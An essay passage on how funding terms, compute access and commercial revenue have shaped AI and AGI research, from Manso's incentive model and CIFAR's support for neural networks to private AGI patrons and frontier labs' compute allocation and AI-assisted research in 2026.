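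Manso's full model also allows for researchers who do nothing in the first period. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness, but it also pushes people towards the known method, so whether it helps depends on which problem is worse. Under the best contract for exploration, the funder commits for a long time, tells researchers quickly how they are doing and pays well for late success. Somebody who fails early and succeeds later should even earn more than somebody who does the reverse, because early success is more common among people who never tried anything new.

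Ederer and Manso, in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, tested the idea on people running a simulated lemonade stand. They could adjust the previous manager's recipe and stay where they were, or look for a better place to sell. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 40% of those who got a share of all the profits ended at the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage. About 80% of those whose pay depended only on profits in the second half of the game ended there. The three groups ranked in the order Manso's model predicts, though an hour-long game is very different from a scientific career.

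Manso told InformationWeek that tenure also promotes exploration, because it protects people from the consequences of failure. But that protection begins only after about six years in which failure can end a career. By the standards of his model, this order is wrong, because professors must succeed early to earn the right to explore.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best evidence that funding terms change scientific work comes from American biology. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, usually pays for a particular project for three to five years, and a scientist who fails to renew the grant can lose the money quickly. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, instead pays selected scientists at their own universities for renewable five-year terms and lets them change topics freely. It is lenient at the first review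 and reduces the money gradually if it doesn't renew.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso's *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s. Because the institute chooses people who are already outstanding, the economists compared them not with ordinary grant holders but with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and mostly relied on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose records most resembled those of the Howard Hughes scientists before appointment, and compared how the output of the two groups changed.

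A Howard Hughes appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The appointed scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than their least successful paper from before the appointment. Their topics changed more, and scientists in a wider range of fields cited their work.

Azoulay and colleagues take the extra failures as a sign that these scientists were taking greater risks, which scientists who were merely rising stars would have no reason to do. But failures grew about as fast as total output, so the proportion of papers that failed hardly changed. The changes in topic are probably better evidence of exploration. The institute's selectors may also have recognised promise in the scientists that didn't show in their records, and the institute gave them more money as well as more freedom.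 The study's design can't fully separate these effects. Still, extra money alone should raise ordinary and outstanding papers by similar amounts, and the outstanding ones rose much more.

### Performance programs in universities

The change that Nilsson described in 1995, from general problem solvers to specialised performance programs, took place in universities as well as companies. Grants and theses help to explain why. In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe, a Stanford doctoral student, built MYCIN to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In a later test, outside experts approved 65% of its recommendations for patients with meningitis, and no more than 62.5% of those made by any member of Stanford's medical faculty. MYCIN was small enough for a thesis, and its result was easy to explain to a funder. A student who had made a general problem solver slightly more general would have had no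 such test to report. MYCIN could help an academic career even though hospitals never put it into routine use.

Nilsson believed AI was at the start of another transition, which would revive the effort to build programs with general, humanlike competence. The revival came, but later than he expected. For the next fifteen years, most university researchers in machine learning worked on separate problems, such as recognising handwriting or filtering email, for which they had standard data and scores. Few of them were studying neural networks, on which the revival eventually depended.

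Some professors worked on general systems throughout. John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon developed ACT-R, and John Laird's at Michigan developed a similar system, Soar, which dates from the early 1980s. These projects suited universities because researchers could publish a paper each time a new version explained another experiment on memory or arithmetic. After decades of work, neither system has come close to the ability of a language model, which suggests that universities lacked more than patience.

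### Neural networks in Canada

Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units, were the most successful exception. Geoffrey Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987. He told the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) that he came partly because it had offered him a fellowship, which let him continue his research alongside his teaching. Governments and private donors fund CIFAR, which supports groups of scientists who stay at their own universities.

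Most AI researchers doubted that neural networks would ever work well. In *Scientific American* in 1992, Hinton predicted that research on them would "sooner or later" discover the methods that evolution had found, and that many applications would then become feasible. The forecast gave no date, so it would have been of little use to an investor, but CIFAR and Canada's national science funder supported him anyway.

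In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on neural computation. They proposed to learn how the brain interprets what it sees and to build machines "capable of learning in ways similar to humans" (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Hinton ran the programme for about ten years. Its early members included Yann LeCun, and its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 students. Ilya Sutskever, who was in Hinton's group at the time, told Toronto Life that the group had about ten students, that AI jobs were scarce and that "we were outsiders".

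The programme had much of what encourages innovation in Manso's model. The fellows had years of support, no product to deliver, and regular contact with colleagues who could tell them whether an idea was good. In 2012 Sutskever, Hinton and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, won the image recognition contest that persuaded companies to invest in deep learning. They trained their network in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

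In 2013, about 25 years after Geoffrey Hinton's first CIFAR fellowship, Google bought a new company he had started with two other men (CIFAR, *Geoffrey Hinton*). CIFAR owned no part of it. Canada's return was mostly in skilled people. Its government advertised the country's lead in AI, and from 2017 it paid for three national AI institutes, one of which Hinton co-founded.

CIFAR has an obvious interest in telling the story this way, and it wasn't the only patron. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published an important network for processing sequences in 1997 while working at public institutions in Germany and Switzerland. The programme is also known because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the small groups that had equally loyal funders and got nowhere. Money wasn't the only obstacle. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues,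 2025) cites the argument that deep learning revived when it did because chips suited to it had become widely available. Because of CIFAR's money, a group of trained people was still working on neural networks when the chips arrived.

### The compute gap

In 2012, a university group could beat the rest of the field with two graphics cards. That is no longer possible for the largest models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, universities made one, and companies and universities made five together.

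The research group Epoch AI chooses notable models by hand, partly for advancing the state of the art, so its list favours expensive ones. Academics are better represented in publications, writing 68% of those on AI in 2024, while companies wrote 11%. Companies working without university partners wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024. The fall may partly reflect frontier labs' growing secrecy, so it doesn't necessarily mean academics have caught up.

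Academics publish so much because most of their research needs little compute. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which the typical academic could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Hao and colleagues also found a median of four processors in the foundation model papers that gave a number, but only about one in six did. When the researchers checked with first authors, 46% had used more than they reported, often on experiments left out of the paper.

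The median project in that survey lasted 123 days. Four processors running continuously for that long do about as much calculation as Meta's processors would do in two minutes. This assumes equally fast chips and counts only the 350,000 that Meta said in 2024 it would buy. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* notes that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 of the same chips in the same week, which put it among the best-equipped universities in the world.

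Academics adapt by choosing problems their computers can handle. Only 13% of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined were about pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous collection of text or images. About half dealt with using finished models, and 36% with adapting them. Gil and Jha describe researchers who are resigned to whatever is feasible. These researchers often prefer a small cluster of their own because it is always available and their students can graduate on time, though the students also have to repair it. Researchers who want time on a national supercomputer must usually say in advance what they expect to find, which is hardest for the most exploratory projects.

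Some evidence suggests that compute matters less than academics say. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed more than 400 American AI researchers for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. More of them named talent than compute as a limit on which projects they took up, and a lack of data was a more common reason than a lack of compute to reject a project. Academics and company researchers gave similar answers. But the survey predates 2024, and researchers who have given up on questions that need a lot of compute may not feel short of it. Evidence from citations is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more computing power got more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from leading conferences on language processing. Citations measure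 influence on other researchers, and a group can earn many of them without training a large model.

The American government is trying to narrow the gap by sharing computers. The pilot of its National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research and teaching teams in two and a half years, and in September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. Earlier programmes mostly helped universities that were already strong, and researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the time on NSF's shared machines from 2014 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, expected wider access to help researchers but not to close the gap with the biggest companies.

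### Whether research topics have narrowed

Academics who chase the same grants and use the same finished models may end up studying the same things. In 2020, Joel Klinger and colleagues concluded that the variety of topics in AI research had stopped growing. Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities, and the leading universities that collaborated most with companies had some of the least varied research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a review of changing norms in the field, connects the narrowing to the growing role of companies.

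*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measures how much vocabulary differs between scientific papers, after removing common stock phrases. Computer science papers have become more alike as researchers gather around deep learning and generative AI, while physics and mathematics papers have hardly changed. The trend in computer science began before chatbots were available, so using them to write papers can't be the main cause. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) compares whose work academic and company researchers cite. Company researchers preferred papers from other companies more strongly than academics preferred academic papers. Papers that needed little compute cited academic work more often.

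This narrowing differs from the one Nilsson described, because many researchers are now working on the same general system. That might be sensible if language models lead all the way to AGI. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think it may repeat an old mistake, because AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades while companies invested heavily in expert systems. They want the field to drop AGI as its main goal and pursue many specific ones. Universities may therefore do little work explicitly about AGI partly because some academics object to the goal, and longer grants wouldn't change their minds.

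### Long projects that still suit universities

A long project suits a university if it is cheap to continue and produces a paper every year or so. Work on mathematical theories of learning meets both conditions, as does work on models of human thought such as ACT-R. Research into how finished language models work also meets them, as long as companies keep releasing models that outsiders can examine. Most of the papers in Hao and colleagues' study relied on such models, especially Meta's Llama.

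Shared tools and data are harder to support, and few careers reward making them. The 2012 contest used images from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li, then a young professor at Princeton, began in 2007 and had trouble getting grants for. Her team spent more than two years labelling pictures before it had much to publish. Companies and universities both used the collection for years afterward. Only 1.5% of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined were mainly about software tools.

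Universities also suit ideas that most companies consider wrong, such as networks that learn from very little data or copy the brain more closely. A professor with tenure and a few students can test these on small problems for years. But to test a promising rival to language models at large scale, they would probably have to borrow a company's computers, and according to Gil and Jha, researchers can't always publish the work they do on those computers.

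## Individual researchers and private patrons

Researchers put years into each project, so they can't spread their time over many of them. A venture fund that backs twenty unrelated projects, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, has an 88% chance that at least one will work. A researcher who gives each project ten years has time for about four in a career and, at the same odds, a 34% chance that at least one will work. Someone can therefore believe that general AI deserves funding and still sensibly decide not to work on it.

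### A researcher's payback

Researchers gain reputation, jobs, pay and sometimes shares, at different times. A paper can bring recognition within a year, and a doctorate can lead to a first job after about five years. Salary comes every month for as long as somebody funds the post. Shares in a start-up usually vest, or become the employee's property in instalments, over about four years, and employees often can't sell them until the company is sold or listed on a stock market.

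Before about 2015, general AI offered few jobs, few well-regarded places to publish and hardly any companies whose shares would rise if the work succeeded. People who said they were working on AGI also risked looking foolish. The long wait for results doesn't explain this, because colleagues usually respect a mathematician who spends ten years on a famous unsolved problem, even if the attempt gets nowhere.

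Shane Legg was a software engineer when he read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and decided that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He went back to university in 2003 to work on it. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had themselves spent years on an idea that most of the field doubted, thought his forecast "pretty crazy" until 2023. As a co-founder of DeepMind, he raised AGI in job interviews to see how applicants would react, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), the presenter recalls that Legg used to call it "the lunatic fringe".

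Sympathetic people felt the stigma too. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik recalls that he began following the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence as a student in 2006. He took its ideas seriously but was embarrassed to mention the institute because the word "singularity" set off "insanity alarms" in listeners. Hodson describes Demis Hassabis stalling on stage before saying "AGI" at the 2010 Singularity Summit, even though the audience was very friendly.

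Legg chose AGI research that a student could afford. He studied AIXI, a theoretical model of the best possible general AI, according to the notice of his thesis defence at the university in Lugano (USI, *Machine Super Intelligence*, 2008). AIXI considers every explanation of its surroundings that a computer program could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run it, because the list of explanations is infinite. Legg also proposed scoring any system's intelligence by its performance across all such surroundings, but nobody can calculate that score exactly either. The work earned him a doctorate, a prize and a post at University College London, where he met Hassabis, but it gave a funder nothing to measure. Legg presented it to 50 people at a London meeting of futurists in October 2009 (Wood, *Halloween nightmare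 scenario, early 2020's*, 2009).

### Legg's parent body and Goertzel's $25 million

That year Legg also wrote a blog post about how to fund AGI safely. He was responding to the Singularity Institute, which he thought wanted a single, centrally coordinated team to work towards a design it could prove correct. Legg compared this to betting on one horse. He preferred a parent organisation, "a kind of AGI VC company", that would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on others with new ideas. Meanwhile, the parent organisation would work on general safety ideas. Once one team made serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

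The parent body would have to recognise progress, which was the hard part in 2009, and have enough control over the leading team to change its plans. Legg went on to co-found a single lab instead. By 2026, several venture firms had copied half of the idea by buying stakes in competing labs, but they can't make the leader slow down, and Anthropic's outside shareholders can't outvote its founders.

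Ben Goertzel, Legg's former employer and the main organiser of AGI as a research field, set out his needs in a 2010 blog post. He and colleagues had just finished a 900-page book on a design called CogPrime, which his group was building as open-source software named OpenCog. He wanted to make an "AGI toddler", a robot or animated character that could respond sensibly when asked to build something surprising out of blocks.

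Goertzel thought 33 people could build generally capable AI. He wanted ten AI programmers, five engineers to make the software run well on many machines, five people to work on robots, five to work on a virtual world, five support staff and three managers. At an average of $130,000 each, they would cost $4.3 million a year, or about $5 million with computers and an office. He expected the work to take five years and therefore $25 million, or as little as $10 million outside the United States, though he said it might take seven or eight years.

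Goertzel had spoken to a number of people who could afford to fund this, and many were interested but not confident enough to pay. He understood their hesitation. An AI expert at their local university would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. Even if they read Kurzweil, supposedly a wild optimist, they would see the date 2029 and start to think about investing around 2025. Goertzel hoped for an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration striking enough to attract funding, but he needed money to build it.

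Ben Goertzel did not want to do narrow AI, but he relied on contracts from impatient customers for practical applications, which his company Novamente carried out. He estimated that his team had built about 40% of CogPrime, but said the needs of Novamente's projects had largely determined which 40%. He added that 40% of a brain would not have 40% of a brain's abilities.

Some people who took AGI seriously didn't want anybody to fund it. AGI had few natural patrons, and some of them had friends who advised against it. One reader told Goertzel he was glad the money hadn't come, because nobody knew how to make such a system safe. Similar worries followed when Vicarious raised $15 million from Peter Thiel's firm and Good Ventures, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which the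 deal would attract $450 million to similar projects over ten years. A third of that would buy about 1,500 person-years of basic research, with no strong incentive for safety, which the post describes as close to the worst case.

$25 million probably would not have been enough. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a questionnaire that Goertzel and two colleagues gave to 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference, only two of whom worked as researchers at major corporations. Their median estimate of when a computer would have a 50% chance of passing the Turing test, by conversing like a person, was 2040. When asked to imagine $100 billion in extra funding, they moved their dates by only a few years. Because of a typing error, some of them read $1 billion instead, and 21 enthusiasts are a small and unusual sample. But they had reason to want the money, and most of them didn't think it was the main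 obstacle.

Goertzel eventually raised money on that scale. In December 2017 his company SingularityNET sold about $36 million of cryptocurrency tokens. The money also had to pay for an online marketplace for AI services, so it wasn't a clean test of his 2010 plan. According to Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he still leads SingularityNET and the OpenCog Foundation and expects AGI in 2029. He has not built a system that rivals the language models.

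### How AGI became the best-paid subject

Pay for AGI researchers rose before the stigma around AGI disappeared. The New York Times found from OpenAI's tax filings that it paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, although it was then a nonprofit with nothing to sell. Large companies wanted the same people for narrow AI work such as image recognition and translation, which had raised the salaries OpenAI had to compete with. By 2023 attitudes had changed too. Legg had become chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, where about 600 people, a quarter of the staff, had joined his discussion group on AGI.

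In the summer of 2025, Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme, roughly $250 million over four years, according to The New York Times. He had already turned down an offer of half that sum. The package would have paid for Goertzel's whole project ten times over. Very few people received such offers, and companies usually pay much of the money in shares that employees lose if they leave early.

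In 2026 the biggest attraction for researchers was a stake in a lab that was about to go public. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, explains why. Google pays researchers partly in its own shares, but it was already worth more than $4 trillion, so those shares could triple only if it became worth more than $12 trillion. Shares in OpenAI or Anthropic had more room to rise, and a listing would let staff sell them. Noam Shazeer had already made several hundred million dollars when Google paid to bring him back from Character.AI, but about 20 months later he left Google again to join OpenAI.

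Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on Gemini, moved to Anthropic at about the same time. *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic* (Love, Mascarenhas and Metz) describes the "rare payday" open to those who joined before a listing. Anthropic listed about five months later. Shazeer will have to wait longer, because OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027.

Money wasn't the only reason researchers left. Love and colleagues report that Google reassigned computing power from one of Shazeer's projects to a team in London shortly before he left. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind in June over its contract with the Pentagon, according to Nolan. An analysis by the venture firm SignalFire, cited in The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals*, found that engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic eleven times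 as often as in the other direction. That ratio probably exaggerates the difference in the companies' appeal, since Anthropic was growing quickly and could recruit from a much larger company.

### Whether the money makes researchers more patient

Four years of vesting is a little shorter than a doctorate, so researchers don't wait longer for their payback than before. Those who joined Anthropic shortly before it listed waited much less. Competition also encourages hurry. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan of working 60-hour weeks for a long time because the company was behind, and said that people burn out. A researcher who may change employers in 20 months has little reason to start a ten-year project.

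In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new staff had to stay six months before any of their shares vested. The company wanted them to take risks without fearing that they would be dismissed before receiving any shares. Manso's model supports that reasoning, though the change also means that staff who leave in their first six months give up less.

High pay may do more to encourage patient research after researchers have received it. Someone with $20 million in the bank can spend ten years on an unfashionable idea without asking anyone. Most of this money is very recent, so we don't know how many researchers will do this. A few people who got rich earlier in other businesses have already tried.

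### Four people who could wait

John Carmack became known for the video games Doom and Quake, and later was chief technology officer of Oculus, the virtual reality company that Facebook bought in 2014. In 2019 he announced that he would work on AGI. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as saying that he had wondered how he would do on a problem "where the solution really isn't in sight" and wanted to try before he got too old. At first he planned to work like a "Victorian gentleman scientist", using his own money.

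Carmack changed his mind in 2022, when his company, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million from investors. Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* reports that he could have put up the money himself, but thought that risking other people's money would give him "a greater sense of discipline and determination". He had no deadline, but chose to answer to investors who might have one. This is consistent with Manso's model, in which pressure discourages idleness as well as exploration.

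Richard Sutton joined Keen in 2023. He had helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and would later share the Turing Award for it. The Logic reported that Keen aimed to have the fundamental algorithms by 2030, and Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's 'Different Path' to Artificial General Intelligence* reported that Carmack gave himself a 60% chance of initial success by then. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes one result, a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick. Most AI programs learn games in a simulation that waits for them to decide, whereas the robot has to cope with the delays of playing in real time. The experiment is a serious attempt to address a real weakness, but the result is still far from AGI.

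Carmack was still doing AI research every day in February 2026, according to PC Gamer's *John Carmack reflects on the hardware that made Wolfenstein 3D*. In July, Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed left Carmack to found Oak Lab. Sutton considers current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and thinks it needs fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak Lab aims to build an AI that keeps learning as it works and uses about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

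Jeff Hawkins, who has waited longest, co-founded Palm, an early maker of handheld computers, and started Numenta in 2005 with his former business partner Donna Dubinsky. He believes that the outer part of the human brain consists of thousands of similar units, each learning its own model of the world by predicting what the senses will detect next. Numenta hasn't published what this research has cost. It sold or licensed software that spots unusual behaviour in computer systems, and later offered ways of running language models faster on ordinary processors. In 2024 Hawkins and his colleagues began the Thousand Brains Project, which gives its software away and has received money from the Gates Foundation. Its programs learn to recognise objects by moving a sensor over them. After two decades, the theory has an audience among neuroscientists but hasn't produced a system that does a wide range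 of tasks.

Marek Rosa, who made his money from the game Space Engineers, put $10 million into GoodAI in Prague, which he founded in 2014. GoodAI ran a prize competition for general AI and organised the conference where the Prague investors spoke in 2018. Its later work has included software for controlling drones and a game whose characters run on language models. Rosa had no investors to satisfy, so pressure for quick returns can't explain GoodAI's move to nearer-term goals. He may have concluded that large companies had found a better route to general AI.

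Jed McCaleb, who co-founded the cryptocurrency businesses Ripple and Stellar, pays for the Astera Institute, a nonprofit. Its AGI programme, Obelisk, began as a small team looking for the principles by which brains learn, and Astera has since expanded its work in neuroscience. Astera started only around 2020, so there is little to judge yet. McCaleb is also paying for a company that builds space stations, which will compete with Astera for his money.

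### The limits of one person's patience

These patrons have kept unfashionable ideas alive, as CIFAR did for neural networks. But CIFAR's researchers had colleagues at other universities to criticise them and a public contest to win, and a private lab can more easily avoid such tests. Numenta published its own benchmark for spotting anomalies, but Hawkins and his critics have no standard test of whether his theory is getting closer to general intelligence. A patron can therefore fund a wrong theory for twenty years, and may find it hard to convince anyone else even if the theory is right.

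A single fortune is also too small to fund AI development at the frontier. Forbes has estimated McCaleb's at around $3 billion. If he spent it as fast as OpenAI expects to use up cash in 2026, it would last 24 days. The patrons' best hope is that the missing ideas are cheap to test, as Sutton believes. A small lab could then use a few machines to show that one of them works. If the lab published the idea, as most of these patrons prefer, OpenAI and Google could apply it at a scale that no patron can afford.

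## How revenue changed research agendas after 2022

OpenAI and Google can scale up a small lab's idea only if they spare the compute to try it. In 2015 a lab lost little by giving chips to a risky project, but by 2026 it lost sales, because customers would have paid to use those chips. The labs have moved their research towards whatever improves their products, as we would expect if payback shapes research, but sales also pay for far more research than any lab could afford before.

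### From a sale to a research project

Anthropic's accounts show that customers paid the company $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and that running Claude for them cost $2.38 billion. Shane Downing estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that about 85 cents of each dollar remained after that cost, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Marketing and cloud companies' cut for reselling Claude reduced the 85 cents to 66.

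Anthropic spent more than half of that remainder on compute for training, research and its own staff. It also ordered far more for later years, buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how well Claude will sell. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the middle of 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending. These contracts have dates, which nobody could ever give for the payback from AGI, so a lab that has signed them needs its next model to sell.

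Suppose a lab has $100 million of compute to assign to one of two research projects. One would improve the model it already sells, with an even chance of bringing in $300 million after a year. The other would build a new kind of system, with a one-in-ten chance of bringing in $10 billion after ten years. At a discount rate of 25%, the new system is worth $107 million today, slightly more than it costs, so a lab with no product to improve would go ahead. But a lab with a product would choose the improvement, which is worth $120 million. A more patient lab with a discount rate of 10% would still choose the new system, because it would be worth $386 million and the improvement only $136 million.

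A lab with plenty of compute could both do research and serve customers, but Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. On average, each dollar it spent on serving them brought in nearly $7. The next dollar would probably have brought in less, but every research project at Anthropic still uses chips that could be serving customers.

### How labs divide their compute

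Anthropic nevertheless uses most of its compute for research and training, and that share has grown along with its sales. The figures in the table come from Tom's Hardware, and some are estimates.

| Use of Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
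| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

A lab with paying customers can keep doing research. But the bottom category is broad. It includes training the next Claude, experiments that may never lead to a product, and the work Claude does for Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how much goes to each use.

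The best figures for the split between training and research are older. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including roughly $2 billion on serving users. Most of the other $5 billion went on experiments, trial runs and unreleased models, rather than the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. That is a lot of exploration, but many of those experiments were probably preparation for the next product.

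Safety research gives a rough idea of how much compute goes to work that customers don't directly ask for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed that labs regularly report how they allocate compute, and began with the company's own figures for one week in July. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety took about 6% of the compute used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. One week is a small sample, and Anthropic chose the week.

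### ChatGPT and long-term research at OpenAI

In February 2026 the Financial Times, drawing on ten current and former employees, reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The Irish Times carried the report as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Researchers at OpenAI have to ask senior executives for compute, and people close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models were often refused or given too little to test their ideas. The teams behind the image generator DALL-E and the video generator Sora felt neglected. One former employee described feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

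Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left in January after seven years. He wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders refused him the compute and staff he asked for, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Pachocki reportedly disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought language models were more promising. He might have refused Tworek's request even at a company with no customers. But when a chief scientist believes in the method that also earns the company's money, scientific judgment and commercial interest favor the same decision, and outsiders can't tell which was the reason for it.

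Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the report's description. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment", including hundreds of projects that extended beyond any single product. He also argued that releasing products improves the science because researchers get feedback sooner.

Chen and the employees could both be right, because he was counting long-term research and they were complaining about the treatment of research outside language models. The long-term goal he mentioned was an automated researcher, which OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 and which builds on the models it already sells. That date was about two years away when he spoke, which is well within the deadline of a venture fund and short by the standards of Bell Labs or the Canadian programme that supported neural networks.

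Competition explains some of the hurry. OpenAI had declared its "code red" over Gemini 3 two months earlier. A former employee told the newspaper that slowing down was riskier for OpenAI because its rivals had stronger models.

Jenny Xiao, a partner at Leonis Capital and a former OpenAI researcher, thought users' habits would protect OpenAI better than having the best model. If so, putting ChatGPT first was sensible. OpenAI has since passed one billion weekly users, but its run rate stopped growing in the autumn. Users seem to have stayed out of habit without spending more.

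### Why the labs concentrated on coding

Much of Anthropic's growth has come from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. The number of organisations that spend $100,000 or more a year on its products grew more than tenfold in twelve months, to almost 12,000. Google, which was slower to prioritise coding, spent much of 2026 trying to catch up.

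Coding is also unusually convenient to train on because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. A lab can give a model millions of attempts and reward the successful ones without paying people to judge them. The labs' own researchers spend much of their time writing code, so a better coding model helps build its successor as well as bringing in money.

This could have become the trap that Voss and Jovanović described, in which engineers drop general ability for something easier to show. It probably hasn't, judging by how OpenAI's agents perform in its own research. Between August and October 2026, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The tasks differ in difficulty, so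 the percentages don't rank the skills, but customers who pay for coding are getting a fairly general system.

But Anthropic depends heavily on this one market. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for its coding tool, Claude Code, is close to its limit, in which case the company could struggle to meet its commitments. It would then have a strong reason to spend its research compute on finding another product that businesses will buy.

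### Research that revenue pays for

Sales now support research on a larger scale than grants ever have. Anthropic spent $5.93 billion in six months on compute for training, research and internal use. The US National Science Foundation, with a budget of about $9 billion a year, spends less than that on all fields of science in the same time. Investors have paid for little of Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion. Some of its bills weren't due yet, but it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money, and customers were paying it more than that every quarter. OpenAI still depends on investors.

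Both companies are spending heavily on getting AI to do AI research. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday put in by people in its research organisation.

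OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. They did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and worst at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from researchers giving the agents different tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

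These agents would be very expensive for anyone outside OpenAI. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October at list prices, four times as much as in mid-August. At that rate, a year's use would cost about $880,000. One of the European Research Council's largest individual grants, about €2.5 million, would pay for a little over three years of it and leave nothing for salaries. OpenAI's own costs are lower, but a professor would have to pay the list price.

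Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. About 30,000 agents worked at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company derived the 26% from its own Slack messages and documents, so outsiders can't easily check it.

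METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Globaia's summary, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October, mainly by helping human researchers, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was withholding details that could speed up other AI developers.

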